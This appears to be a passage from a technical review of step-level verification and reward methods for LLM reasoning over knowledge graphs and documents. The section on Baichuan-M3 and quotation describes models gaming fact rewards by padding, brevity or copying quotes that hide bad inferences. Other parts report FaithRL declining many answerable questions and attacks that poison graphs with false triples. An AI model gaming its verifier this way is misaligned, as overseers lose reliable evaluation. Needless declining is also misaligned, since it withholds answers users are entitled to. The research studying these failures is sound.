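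The last column follows the method of Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*. A judge gives each sentence of the reasoning a verdict V, which is 1 if the evidence supports the sentence and 0 if not. The method then multiplies the advantage of every token in that sentence by a weight:

- α + (1 − α)V if the response's advantage is positive
- α + (1 − α)(1 − V) if it is zero or negative

The best results came with α = 0, the value used in the table. Training then rewards supported steps in good responses and penalizes unsupported steps in bad ones. It neither rewards nor penalizes unsupported steps in correct responses. If every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are 0, so training does not discourage unsupported steps on questions that the model always gets right.

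### What FaithRL's judge accepts

The judge is Llama 3.3 70B. It compares each sentence with a short list of the facts needed to answer the question, such as "Freddie Mercury died in year 1991". The researchers prepared this list from MuSiQue's breakdown of its questions. The judge accepts a sentence only if it makes a meaningful assertion that these facts support. It rejects plans, restatements and any true fact that the question doesn't require.

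When Qwen2.5 7B was trained on MuSiQue with a step reward, the share of steps that the judge accepted rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. The share hardly changed with GRPO alone or with TruthRL, a method that also penalizes wrong answers. Unlike an accuracy score, this is direct evidence that a step reward changes the reasoning. But the same judge set the rewards and measured the improvement, and the model could raise the share just by leaving out plans and restatements.

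Another test in the paper, on 39,876 MuSiQue questions, gave a less favourable result. The judge rated the whole response as strictly faithful for 36% of questions before training and 26% afterwards, although the share of responses that used all the necessary evidence rose from 26% to 39%. The judge may have applied a different standard in this test, because it compared the steps with the supplied context. Still, a higher share of acceptable steps evidently doesn't guarantee more faultless responses.

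### Fewer wrong answers and more refusals

FaithRL also changes the reward for the answer. Let x and y be the shares of questions that the model gets right and wrong before training. The reward is y for a correct answer, −x for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer a question that has an answer. Answering is then better than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds x / (x + y). Before training, Qwen2.5 7B got 59.2% of the MuSiQue test right and 16.3% wrong, which would put the threshold at 78%. With an answer-only reward, guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right.

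Gui and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The table gives average results for Qwen2.5 7B on versions of 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue in which unanswerable questions count for half the score. For those questions, "I don't know" is the correct answer.

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with an answer-only reward | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| GRPO plus the step check | 77.8 | 12.0 |
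| GRPO plus the new answer reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| FaithRL (both changes) | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Most of the fall in wrong answers comes from the new answer reward. When the researchers added the step check to it, accuracy rose by 2.6 points and wrong answers fell by another 1.5 points. Without the new answer reward, the step check lowered accuracy by 5 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, full FaithRL gave 84.3% correct answers and 9.8% wrong ones, compared with 80.7% and 16.1% for GRPO.

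FSPO and KnowRL, two earlier methods that include a reward for factual accuracy, worked less well. Qwen2.5 7B gave 18.3% wrong answers after training with FSPO and 20.1% after training with KnowRL, both higher than before training. Gui and colleagues argue that such rewards can encourage statements that are true but irrelevant.

Results are worse on questions that have an answer, but the averages don't show this. The next table covers only those questions, again for Qwen2.5 7B and in percent.

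| Question set | Correct: GRPO | Correct: FaithRL | Wrong: GRPO | Wrong: FaithRL | Declined: GRPO | Declined: FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 82.0 | 78.0 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| HotpotQA | 86.8 | 79.8 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 11.9 |
| MuSiQue | 65.9 | 54.2 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 36.7 |

On MuSiQue, the model trained with FaithRL declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered from the documents. When it did answer, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained with GRPO. Before training, the model declined about 49% of these questions, so FaithRL did not introduce the refusals. It reduced them less than GRPO, which eliminated most of them.

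One of the paper's examples shows how strict the scoring can be. The question was where Henri Christophe and other slaves held their uprising, and the researchers had removed the evidence for the reference answer, Saint-Domingue. The GRPO model's answer, "Haiti", counted as wrong. The FaithRL model's reasoning stated that the uprising clearly took place in Haiti, but the model earned the full reward because it answered "I don't know", on the grounds that it lacked a more specific location.

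### Rewarding each step or the whole response

FaithRL doesn't compare step-level feedback with the same verdicts given as one score for the whole response, so its results don't show whether the feedback has to be tied to individual steps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *FaithMed*, using two small Qwen3 models that search medical literature before answering.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scores steps against 15 yes-or-no criteria based on evidence-based medicine. The criteria cover five activities: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. The judge applies only the criteria that fit each step, so it doesn't mark down a first search for failing to appraise evidence that the model hasn't retrieved yet. To calculate a step's advantage, the method compares its score with the scores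 of steps from similar situations in other responses. It then multiplies this advantage by 0.05 and adds the result to the advantage for the final answer.

The table shows average percentage accuracy on seven medical benchmarks. In the last two columns, the models first learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, after worked solutions | 4B, after worked solutions |
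|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| Answer only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Answer plus criteria for the whole response | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Answer plus criteria for each step | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

Scoring the whole response barely improved on the answer-only reward, while scoring each step added 5 to 7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit, since a single score may penalize an early search for poor reasoning that came much later. When the model had already trained on the worked solutions, however, step rewards added only 1 to 2 points, so good examples may teach much of the same thing.

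The reasoning also met more of the criteria. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the score for acquiring evidence rose from 30% to 54%, and the score for applying it rose from 23% to 41%. In one example, a 12-year-old with leprosy had four skin patches, and the retrieved guidance reserved a three-drug treatment for patients with at least six. The model without this training chose three drugs, while the trained model chose two based on the number of patches.

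These scores don't count unsupported steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to meet the criteria and still make unsupported claims. One ablation with the smaller model fits that concern. Without the criteria for appraising evidence, the appraisal score fell by 9.4 points, but the score for applying evidence barely changed. If the model had become worse at judging evidence, it should also have applied it less well. However, removing the criteria for asking or acquiring lowered some later scores, so the evidence is mixed.

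### Padding, brevity and quotation

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, describe two ways a model can game a reward for supported claims. They trained a medical model with 235 billion parameters and checked the claims in its answers, not the steps of its reasoning.

An 8-billion-parameter model first splits each answer into single claims. It finds about 73% of the claims that GPT-5 finds, but runs fast enough for training. A search agent then looks for evidence in medical sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. One round of training can produce thousands of claims, but different answers to the same question repeat many of them, so the system stores its verdicts. For each new claim, it checks for an identical stored claim, then for one with nearly the same meaning. The share of claims with a stored verdict grew from under 40% to about 80%, which cut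 searches by roughly 85%. However, the system may treat two claims that differ only in a drug's dosage as the same.

The simplest penalty is the share of claims that are false, which a model can lower by padding its answer with trivial truths. If two of ten claims are false, adding ten true ones cuts the penalty from 20% to 10% without correcting anything. A model can also lower the penalty by saying less. When Dou and colleagues trained with this penalty, false claims became rarer, but the model's medical reasoning got much worse. With no penalty, the rate of false claims rose to about 8%.

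The remedy has two parts. First, the reward merges claims that mean the same thing and gives more weight to those closest in meaning to a sentence in the answer. Second, the penalty increases with the answer's score for medical quality. An answer that scores below 0.75 gets almost no penalty, one at 0.85 gets half the full penalty, and one above 0.95 gets nearly all of it. With this reward, false claims fell to about 3.5% and the reasoning score stayed close to its starting level.

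The weighting probably doesn't stop every kind of padding. Merging removes paraphrases, but a trivial new fact in its own sentence closely matches that sentence, so it would still get a high weight.

A model can also satisfy a judge safely by quoting, because a copied fact always has support. In both examples that Gui and colleagues publish, the FaithRL model quotes long passages from the documents. In one, it has to find a song on Coolio's greatest-hits album that samples Stevie Wonder. It quotes a passage stating that the album's songs come from three earlier albums, one of which is called *Gangsta's Paradise*. The model treats this album title as the title of a song on the compilation and gives it as the answer, which is correct. The researchers describe every step as a valid contribution, although the quoted passage doesn't support the last one. This shows that an accurate quotation can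 hide a bad inference, though two examples can't show how often this happens.

### Reasoning after the verifier is gone

The best test of lasting improvement is to give the trained model new questions without a verifier. Gui and colleagues trained their model only on MuSiQue, then did this with two mathematics tests. After the model had answered, a judge compared each step with a reference solution.

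| Test | Training | Correct answers | Steps accepted | Steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GRPO | 72.3% | 3,867 | 1,861 |
| GSM8K | FaithRL | 86.9% | 3,584 | 1,254 |
| MATH500 | GRPO | 46.6% | 1,441 | 1,750 |
| MATH500 | FaithRL | 53.6% | 1,098 | 1,000 |

The FaithRL model wrote a third fewer rejected steps than the GRPO model on GSM8K and 43% fewer on MATH500. Part of this improvement came from writing fewer steps overall, since it also wrote fewer accepted steps. Its answers were still more accurate on both tests. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so FaithRL may have improved the model's mathematics or only avoided damage that GRPO caused. A correct solution that used another method could also lose marks for differing from the reference.

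Baichuan-M3 also kept its improvement when it could not search. Dou and colleagues used HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, to compare versions trained with and without the fact reward. The reward lowered refuted claims from 4.7% to 2.5% and uncertain ones from 3.6% to 2.1%, while the overall score fell from 66.2 to 65.1. These rates come from a stricter version of the verifier used in training, which misses some of the same errors. They are also percentages of the claims made, so they don't show whether the model made fewer claims.

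The researchers also probed the model's knowledge and compared it with what the model wrote. After training, 44.9% of the model's refuted claims matched its mistaken knowledge, a larger share than before. The researchers conclude that the reward mainly stops the model from contradicting its knowledge and doesn't teach it new facts. If so, this kind of training can't replace a source for facts the model has never learned.

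### Training whole paths without a step check

In *Explore-on-Graph*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for letting the model write its whole path freely. They say that methods that rely on rules or worked examples tend to find only familiar kinds of path. For example, a search for Google employees in London might follow "employee" and then "lives in", but miss someone who works for Google's subsidiary YouTube.

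The model receives the question and the relevant part of the graph as text. It first learns from reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 3,537 examples for CWQ. Reinforcement learning then rewards the F1 score of its answers. A final stage adds a path reward, which is the share of triples on a reference path whose two entities and relation all appear somewhere in the reasoning, even if they are in separate sentences. This encourages the model to mention the right facts but doesn't penalize invented ones.

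The table compares the model's hit rate on CWQ, in percent, with those of two systems that use constrained decoding, GCR and Decoding on Graphs.

| Hops needed | GCR | Decoding on Graphs | Explore-on-Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 75.1 | 83.5 |
| 2 | 71.9 | 74.1 | 79.1 |
| 3 | 62.1 | 69.9 | 83.2 |
| 4 or more | 47.7 | 63.3 | 76.8 |
| All questions | 68.2 | 73.7 | 82.6 |

The trained model leads at every depth, most clearly on long paths. Part of its lead over GCR may come from GCR's usual two-hop limit, and GCR also has to choose its paths without seeing the graph. GCR's published hit rate is higher, at 75.8%. Yan and colleagues report 86.6% for their own model in their main results, but 82.6% in their ablations and repeated runs. On WebQSP, where paths are short, the three systems are within about 1.5 points of each other.

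Most of the improvement came from the answer reward, which raised the hit rate on CWQ from 70.5% after the worked examples alone to 81.5%. Adding the path reward raised it to 82.6% and made CWQ responses about a quarter shorter.

None of these figures measures how many links the model invented. The nearest evidence is a count of the triples it explored. Reinforcement learning raised the share of necessary triples the model found from 61.5% to 72.3%. But the model was no more selective, and still explored about 2.9 triples for each correct one.

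One example that the paper presents as a success contains an unsupported step. The question asks which country imports from Japan and has the ISO number 736, but the supplied graph contains no ISO numbers. The trained model wrote that the correct answer was Sudan, looked for a path from Japan to Sudan, and assumed that Sudan had the right number. It may have learned to do this from its training examples, because Gemini was given the correct answer when it wrote them. GCR, which could only write paths that exist in the graph, answered Tanzania.

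## What happens when the knowledge source is incomplete or wrong

Gaps in the knowledge source make a verifier reject true steps. For example, no verifier could have confirmed an answer to the question about ISO number 736, because the supplied graph contained no ISO numbers. If the source contains false facts, a verifier will accept wrong steps that match them.

### Two readings of a missing fact

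Suppose a model writes that JaMarcus Russell was born in Mobile, and the knowledge graph has no birthplace for him. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the graph is false, so the verifier rejects the step. The open-world assumption treats the missing fact as unknown, so the verifier can report only a lack of evidence. Nguyen and colleagues used the closed-world assumption when they compared chains of thought with Freebase. *BioKGBench* (2024), a set of biomedical tests for AI agents, has separate labels for claims that research papers support, claims they refute, and claims for which there is not enough information.

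*What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise called the partial completeness assumption: if the graph lists at least one value for an entity and a relation, it is assumed to list them all. The claim that Russell was born in Tampa then counts as false if the graph gives Mobile as his birthplace, but as unknown if it gives no birthplace. This suits relations with a single value but works less well for siblings, because if the graph lists only one of a person's two brothers, the other would be counted as false.

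The choice also affects how reliable an inference rule appears. For example, a rule that people with the same parent are siblings might predict 100 sibling facts, of which the graph contains 40. Under the closed-world reading, the rule is right 40% of the time. If 40 of the 60 missing facts concern people with no listed siblings, the partial completeness assumption leaves those out, and the rule is right on 40 of the remaining 60 predictions, or 67%.

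### How gaps add up along a path

If each needed fact has an independent probability c of being in the source, the source can fully support a path of n facts with probability cⁿ.

| Share of facts in the source | Two-step paths | Three-step paths | Ten-step paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 11% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

If the knowledge source covers 80% of the facts needed, even a perfect verifier would reject at least one step in about half of all correct three-step paths, however often the model retried.

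Gaps in a real source are unlikely to be independent. If coverage is 98% for half the questions and 62% for the other half, the average is still 80%, but the source can support 59% of three-step paths. Many questions also have more than one route to the answer. *CBR-iKB* (2022) reports that deleting half of all triples at random affected only 15% of questions. Experiments that delete triples at random may therefore make systems look more robust than they are, because most questions remain fully answerable.

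### What a system can do about a gap

A system that can't find Russell's birthplace has four main choices.

| Choice | What happens next | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the step | The model proposes another step or path | It settles on a supported fact that doesn't answer the question |
| Abstain | The question stays unanswered | The system loses an answer that the model knew |
| Search further | The system looks for the birthplace elsewhere | It finds nothing, or finds an unreliable source |
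| Use the model's memory | The model fills in the birthplace itself | The step may be false, and a reader can't trace it |

GCR's answer of "Tanzania" illustrates the first risk. ReFactX often abstains, and Think-on-Graph answers from memory when its search fails.

*Generate-on-Graph* (2024) has the model fill gaps in the graph from memory as a regular part of the search. Its test questions come from WebQSP and CWQ, but some of the triples on the reference path are missing from the graph. If the graph no longer gives Cupertino's time zone, for example, the model can supply "Pacific Standard Time" and continue the search.

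To test how well systems cope without this kind of recall, Zhou and colleagues replaced the names of entities with random numbers. They also made sure that each answer could still be inferred from the graph. For a question about Justin Bieber's brother, they would delete the triple that names the brother but keep those linking both boys to their father.

Generate-on-Graph did badly on this test. On a small graph of family relations, its hit rate fell only from 60% to 58%, but many questions had several correct answers, and the system mostly found the ones whose triples were still there. Among the questions it got right, the share for which it also found the answer whose triple had been deleted fell from 96% to 28%. On a larger graph drawn from Freebase, the hit rate fell from 46% to 20%.

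Other systems also lost accuracy. RoG's hit rate fell from 69.5% to 63.0% and Plan-on-Graph's from 57.6% to 45.3%, both measured under more lenient scoring. About 70% of failures across the systems happened because the search didn't retrieve the alternative path. In the other 30%, the model had the path but still answered wrongly. For example, when asked for the actor Ian Holm's spouse, one system retrieved a triple naming Penelope Wilton and answered "Marriage". *Explore-over-Graph* (2026), which describes a system built to recover missing paths, also attributes most of that system's remaining failures to retrieval.

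Scores rose considerably when Zhou and colleagues restored the entities' names, which suggests that the models were using memorized facts. A high score on an incomplete graph may therefore be a poor measure of how well a system reasons from the remaining facts.

One weakness of the test is that the researchers kept inference rules that held in as few as 30% of observed cases. For example, one path infers the currency of *Annie Hall*'s budget from the film's country, a place in that country and the currency used to report that place's economic output. The conclusion is plausible, but a strict verifier could reasonably reject it.

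### Whether to accept facts the graph lacks

*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) compares filling gaps from memory with filling them from documents. Generate-on-Graph accepts every fact the model recalls. The paper's own system, TGComplete, searches Wikipedia for the missing fact and has a model judge whether the passages support it. If the support is too weak, TGComplete searches up to twice more, and it leaves the gap open if the support is still too weak. A third version applies TGComplete's verifier to the facts Generate-on-Graph recalls.

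The table shows results for 300 questions from each set, after the researchers deleted important triples with a probability of 40%. A separate language model judged whether a passage supported each added fact. All figures are percentages.

| System | CWQ: correct answers | CWQ: added facts with support | WebQSP: correct answers | WebQSP: added facts with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-on-Graph | 39.3 | 2.3 | 64.0 | 3.5 |
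| Generate-on-Graph with verifier | 38.7 | 11.1 | 62.0 | 3.5 |
| TGComplete | 38.3 | 16.8 | 68.3 | 11.7 |

The differences in accuracy between Generate-on-Graph and TGComplete could be due to chance. TGComplete's added facts were supported more often than Generate-on-Graph's, but the separate judge still found no adequate support for more than 80% of them. TGComplete's own verifier had accepted them all, so it was evidently too lenient by the judge's standard. The two models agreed only moderately on what counts as support, so the exact rate is uncertain.

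Because the researchers knew which triples they had deleted, they could also check whether unsupported facts were false. Between 76% and 96% of the correct added facts had no supporting passage, even after a search through all 6,040 articles in the collection. Among the facts that TGComplete rejected, 24% were correct on CWQ and 50% on WebQSP. A verifier that treats a lack of textual support as proof of an error would therefore often be wrong.

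The gap may be smaller with a better search. Kang and colleagues required a single passage to mention both entities and establish the relation between them, so they didn't count facts that follow only from several passages together.

Rejecting so many correct facts reduced accuracy only slightly because few answers depended on them. Between 3% and 9% of the correct answers relied on an unsupported added fact. For another 12% to 31%, the graph contained no path to the answer even with the added facts, so the model must have answered from memory. Strict checks on added facts therefore don't ensure that a path supports every answer.

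### Which missing facts matter most

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested in *MissDiag* whether the location of a gap matters. They gave 13 systems 1,050 questions, each with a small set of triples, and removed up to 30% of the triples in different ways. The table shows how many F1 points five of the systems lost.

| System | F1 with all triples | Loss: random triples | Loss: triples near the question's entity | Loss: triples near the answer |
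|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev, trained for the task | 80.8 | 4.5 | −1.2 | 11.9 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, given the triples | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, given the triples | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 17.0 |

Removing triples near the answer hurt every system the most, lowering scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing triples near the question's entity made little difference to most systems and helped some of the trained ones, possibly because it removed distractions. In step-wise checking, the last steps of a path therefore often need support the most.

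Think-on-Graph, Generate-on-Graph and the smaller Qwen system all used the same language model. With complete evidence, simply giving that model the triples worked best. Without the triples near the answer, its score fell to 64.0, below Think-on-Graph's 68.1. Generate-on-Graph, the only one of the three designed for missing facts, scored lowest, at 61.9. These scores don't show how often a system abstained or gave an unsupported answer, so Think-on-Graph may have done better partly by relying on the model's memory.

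A new source may also add little to what a model has already learned. When Luo and colleagues applied GCR to medical questions without further training, accuracy rose from 64% to 66% with one general-purpose model and from 75% to 79% with another. The medical graph may have lacked many of the facts the questions required, or the models may have already learned the facts it contained. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is correct.

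### SAFE with a missing passage

The main SAFE experiments left out the 3% to 14% of validation questions for which Kwon and colleagues' pipeline had found no supported path, so SAFE's accuracy might be lower on an unfiltered set.

Some of the excluded questions had real faults. One asks for the nationality of the director of the film *3000 Nights*. The passages describe her as Palestinian, but the reference answer is "Lebanon". Another asks which film earned Lauren Bacall's husband his only Oscar. The passages mention Humphrey Bogart's Oscar for *The African Queen* and a radio series he made with Bacall, but not that the two were married.

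The pipeline also excluded some sound questions. One, which compares two films, asks whether Spede Pasanen or Steven Spielberg is older. The passages give both men's dates of birth and name the film each directed. Kwon and colleagues don't report how many exclusions were mistakes like this.

Adding 5,300 examples based on unverifiable questions to the verifier's training data also lowered SAFE's average accuracy, from 85.6% to 83.0%. The researchers conclude that these examples teach the verifier to approve steps that the passages can't support. That is plausible, but they measured answer accuracy, not how many bad steps the verifier approved.

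In a separate experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one passage needed to answer each question. They trained the verifier to recognise missing evidence and write a search query, and a keyword search then returned three passages from the full collection. They tested three generators on 100 questions from each of the three Wikipedia sets. Average accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. The same generators averaged a similar 87% with SAFE in another small test, where no passages were missing.

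The generators answered 44.9% of the questions correctly without a passage they supposedly needed, presumably by guessing, using their memory or finding clues in the other passages.

The experiment's conditions favour searching further. Every question had a gap in its evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how often the verifier would search unnecessarily when the evidence is complete. The missing passage was also in a collection of Wikipedia text, whereas in practice the needed fact may not be in any source the system can search.

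It also reveals little about false evidence. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) distinguishes declining to answer when evidence is insufficient from recognising that evidence is wrong. SAFE's verifier could detect a missing passage because the path had a gap that no other passage filled. If a passage instead gave the wrong director for a film, the generator would copy the wrong name and the verifier would find a passage that supports it, so the path would have no gap.

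### When the source contains false facts

If the knowledge source contains errors, a verifier can approve wrong reasoning steps with complete confidence. Better matching can't prevent this, because those steps already match the source.

GCR's guarantee of "zero hallucination" has the same limit. Luo and colleagues assume that facts in knowledge graphs are usually verified, but a path that includes a false triple still counts as free of hallucination under their definition.

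In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added small numbers of false triples to the graphs used by four systems, including RoG and GCR. The systems retrieved at least one false triple for more than 90% of the affected questions, and their answers became substantially worse. Models that were better at reasoning with graphs were also more sensitive to the false triples. Some models ignored a false triple because it conflicted with what they had learned in training, so the memory that lets a model give unsupported answers can also protect it from a bad source.

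In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how much harm false documents can do. They turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles, then had a language model write faulty versions of each. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of questions correctly without documents and 98.6% with accurate ones. With documents that gave a false answer, it got 27% right, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

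Across the five models tested, documents that asserted wrong answers did more harm than those with altered numbers or irrelevant filler. A model can answer from its own knowledge when a document is useless, but it has to reject what the document says when it is wrong. The score with accurate documents was near-perfect partly because each article had been written from a test question and contained the answer. None of the systems had a step-wise verifier, and one that checked steps against the same false documents would probably have accepted steps that repeated their errors.

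### Errors in automatically built graphs

False triples can get into a knowledge graph without an attack. Companies increasingly use language models to extract graphs from their documents, and the models make mistakes. In *AgentKGV* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 451 triples from an automatically built Korean enterprise graph and found that 114 of them, or 25%, were false. *AgentKGV* doesn't explain how the triples were chosen, so this may not be the error rate of the whole graph.

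They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find such errors by searching documents. Its F1 score for detecting false triples was 0.44 after the first stage of training and 0.42 after the second. Labelling every triple false would have scored 0.40. The same method scored 0.87 on an English test set whose false triples the researchers had created by swapping in similar entities. Real extraction errors seem much harder to detect than artificial ones, so results on artificial errors may overstate how well a company could clean up its graph.

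Keeping the original text available may limit the effect of gaps and errors in a knowledge graph. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) describes a retrieval system, CS-RAG, that can recover evidence from the source passages as well as from the graph. On HotpotQA, its exact-match score stayed between 52.7% and 54.3% with graphs from three different builders. This suggests that CS-RAG is robust to flaws in the graph, but access to the passages wouldn't help if the passages themselves were wrong.

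### Outdated facts and faulty reference answers

A triple can also become false over time. Ollanta Humala was president of Peru from 2011 to 2016, so a triple that lists him as president without those dates still looks current. Kang and colleagues tested systems on 200 questions that depend on recent facts, some from 2025. Generate-on-Graph answered 13.5% correctly and TGComplete 14.5%, far below their scores on the questions with deleted triples.

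Many question sets contain similar errors in their reference answers. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* inspected more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets and judged an average of 57% to be correct. The figure was 52% for 100 questions from WebQSP and 49% for 300 from CWQ, the two sets used in most of the graph experiments described here. It was 30% for 60 questions from GrailQA.

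Not all of the rejected questions have a wrong answer. Some are ambiguous, such as what George Wilson does for a living, since the name could refer to several athletes or to a character in *The Great Gatsby*. Some have no factual answer, such as what to do with children in Atlanta today. Others come with only one of several correct answers.

These faults make very high scores hard to interpret. GCR's hit rate on WebQSP is about 92%. If only 52% of the questions are sound, at least 40% of all questions are faulty ones on which GCR still matched the reference answer. Some of those matches may be right, for example when the reference answer is merely incomplete. In other cases, GCR and the question set may share the same mistake.

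The reference answers for WebQSP and CWQ come from Freebase, the same graph that the systems search, so the answers and the graph are likely to share mistakes. Accuracy on these datasets therefore partly measures agreement with Freebase, and comparisons with models that don't use a graph may favour the graph-based systems.

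## What step-wise checking costs in calls, tokens and time

Generating the whole reasoning path at once takes one call, or request, to the language model. A step-wise system may need ten or more calls, and it usually has to wait for each reply before making the next.

Times from different papers are not comparable because the hardware and models differ. For example, Think-on-Graph took 16 seconds per question in one paper. In another, FiDeLiS took 74 seconds when it used Think-on-Graph's retrieval, with about the same number of calls. Each comparison below therefore uses figures from a single paper.

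### Lookups and model calls

Luo and colleagues timed several systems on WebQSP, running each on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The table gives averages per question.

| System | Hit rate (%) | Seconds | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, then one answer | 79.0 | 1.8 | 1 | 330 |
| RoG | 85.7 | 2.6 | 2 | 521 |
| GCR | 92.6 | 3.6 | 2 | 231 |
| Think-on-Graph | 75.1 | 16.1 | 11.6 | 7,069 |

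GCR checks every token of its paths, more often than any other system here, but took only one second longer than RoG, which generates its plans without checking them. Each GCR check is a lookup in the prefix tree, whereas Think-on-Graph calls a language model several times per hop. Think-on-Graph took 4.5 times as long as GCR and read 31 times as many tokens.

The token counts make GCR look more efficient than it is because they include only input tokens. GCR also generates ten paths and ten provisional answers per question, which slows it down. It took 1.4 seconds with one path and 7.8 seconds with twenty. Luo and colleagues did not time GCR with the constraint switched off, so we don't know how much time the lookups add.

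Building the prefix tree for a new question takes 0.28 seconds, which the 3.6 seconds may already include. Finding the paths in the graph takes only 0.013 seconds of this, and splitting the paths into tokens and storing them takes most of the rest. A two-hop tree takes up about half a megabyte, and a developer can build trees for popular entities in advance.

Longer paths are harder to handle because the number of paths grows exponentially with length. If every entity had 30 links, a starting point would have 900 two-hop paths and 27,000 three-hop paths.

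GCR also requires training, which Think-on-Graph does not. Fine-tuning its 8-billion-parameter model took 14.5 hours on two A100s. That adds about 3.6 seconds of GPU time per question when spread over 29,000 questions.

### How many candidates the model reads

The number of calls is a poor guide to cost because some calls contain far more text than others. Sui and colleagues show this by changing how FiDeLiS finds candidate steps. The three versions in the table each averaged 10.7 calls on WebQSP and 15.2 on CWQ.

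| Source of candidates | WebQSP: seconds | WebQSP: tokens | CWQ: seconds | CWQ: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiDeLiS's own search | 43.8 | 2,452 | 74.6 | 2,741 |
| Simple similarity search | 48.4 | 2,873 | 78.4 | 3,093 |
| Think-on-Graph's retrieval | 74.3 | 6,437 | 132.6 | 5,372 |

With Think-on-Graph's retrieval, FiDeLiS took about 1.7 times as long and was less accurate. A good shortlist therefore saves time and improves the answers. The identical call counts are a little suspicious, because FiDeLiS stops when it rates a path as sufficient, and different candidates should sometimes make it stop at a different point. The reported count may come from only one version.

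Longer reasoning paths also take more calls and time. FiDeLiS made 42% more calls and took 70% longer on CWQ questions than on WebQSP questions, which need fewer hops. If it keeps N paths at a time and searches to depth D, it makes at most ND + D + 1 calls. With both set to four, the limit is 21 calls, 16 of which choose which links to follow. Most of the calls therefore come from searching several paths, not from verifying them.

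A faster model can shorten the wait without reducing the number of calls. With GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-3.5, FiDeLiS took 24.3 seconds on WebQSP, but its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 76.5%.

The medical system BAR also saves tokens, mainly by filtering the candidate links before the model reads them. Chen and colleagues compared it with adapted versions of Think-on-Graph, which does not verify the links it retrieves, and VoG, which verifies each step. BAR used about two thirds as many tokens as Think-on-Graph and half as many as VoG, but it made more calls than Think-on-Graph.

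By these ratios, the adapted VoG used roughly a third more tokens than the adapted Think-on-Graph. A judge rated 59% of VoG's citations relevant on one collection of hospital records, compared with 53% for Think-on-Graph, and 57% compared with 50% on the other. Verification may not explain the whole improvement, since the two systems also plan their searches differently. On the study's main measure of prediction quality, VoG was slightly worse on the first collection and better on the second.

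### Retries in SAFE

SAFE needs at least two calls per step, one to write the step and one to check it. The question about which film's director died earlier took six accepted steps and one retry, for a total of 14 calls. If every step used all three retries and the path reached its limit of ten steps, the total would be 80.

In practice, SAFE rarely comes close to that limit. Kwon and colleagues report average accuracy above 84% with fewer than 15 calls per question. When they varied the maximum number of steps and retries, the best combination, 13 steps and three retries, reached 84.7%. The default of ten steps and three retries reached 84.4% with less computation.

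Allowing more than three retries barely improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it slightly. This fits the earlier argument that a step accepted after several rejections deserves more suspicion. Self-checking was a worse use of computation because extra retries greatly increased the number of calls without a comparable gain in accuracy.

BAR shows a similar limit. Its predictions were best with a maximum search budget of 8 and became slightly worse at higher budgets, while token use kept rising. When a check fails, BAR does not restore the budget used by the search that led to it.

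### Why cached tokens are cheaper but not free

Each SAFE call repeats most of the text of the previous one, including the instructions, the question and all ten passages. Prefix caching avoids processing this text again by storing the intermediate values the model computes for each token. These values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the next call starts with the same text, the server can reuse them and process only the new text.

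Kwon and colleagues measured the effect over 3,000 questions. Dividing their totals by the number of questions gives these averages.

| Model | Tokens processed | From the cache | Newly computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 14,600 | 11,000 | 3,600 |
| Verifier | 33,500 | 31,800 | 1,700 |
| Both | 48,100 | 42,800 | 5,300 |

The cache supplied 89% of the tokens. The verifier used 70% of all tokens but less than a third of the newly computed ones, because its long prompt changes little between calls.

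The model still has to relate each new token to all the cached ones, and the cached values take up GPU memory. SAFE needs two sets of these values because its generator and verifier are separate models. Model providers may also charge for cached tokens at a reduced rate. If that rate were a tenth of the normal price, SAFE's input would cost as much as 9,600 ordinary tokens per question, and cached tokens would make up 45% of the bill.

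A single generator call in SAFE probably has a little over 2,000 input tokens, assuming about seven calls to each model. A model that wrote its whole chain after reading one such prompt would have roughly a quarter of SAFE's input cost, even with the discount. Kwon and colleagues seem too generous in calling SAFE's extra cost "practically negligible".

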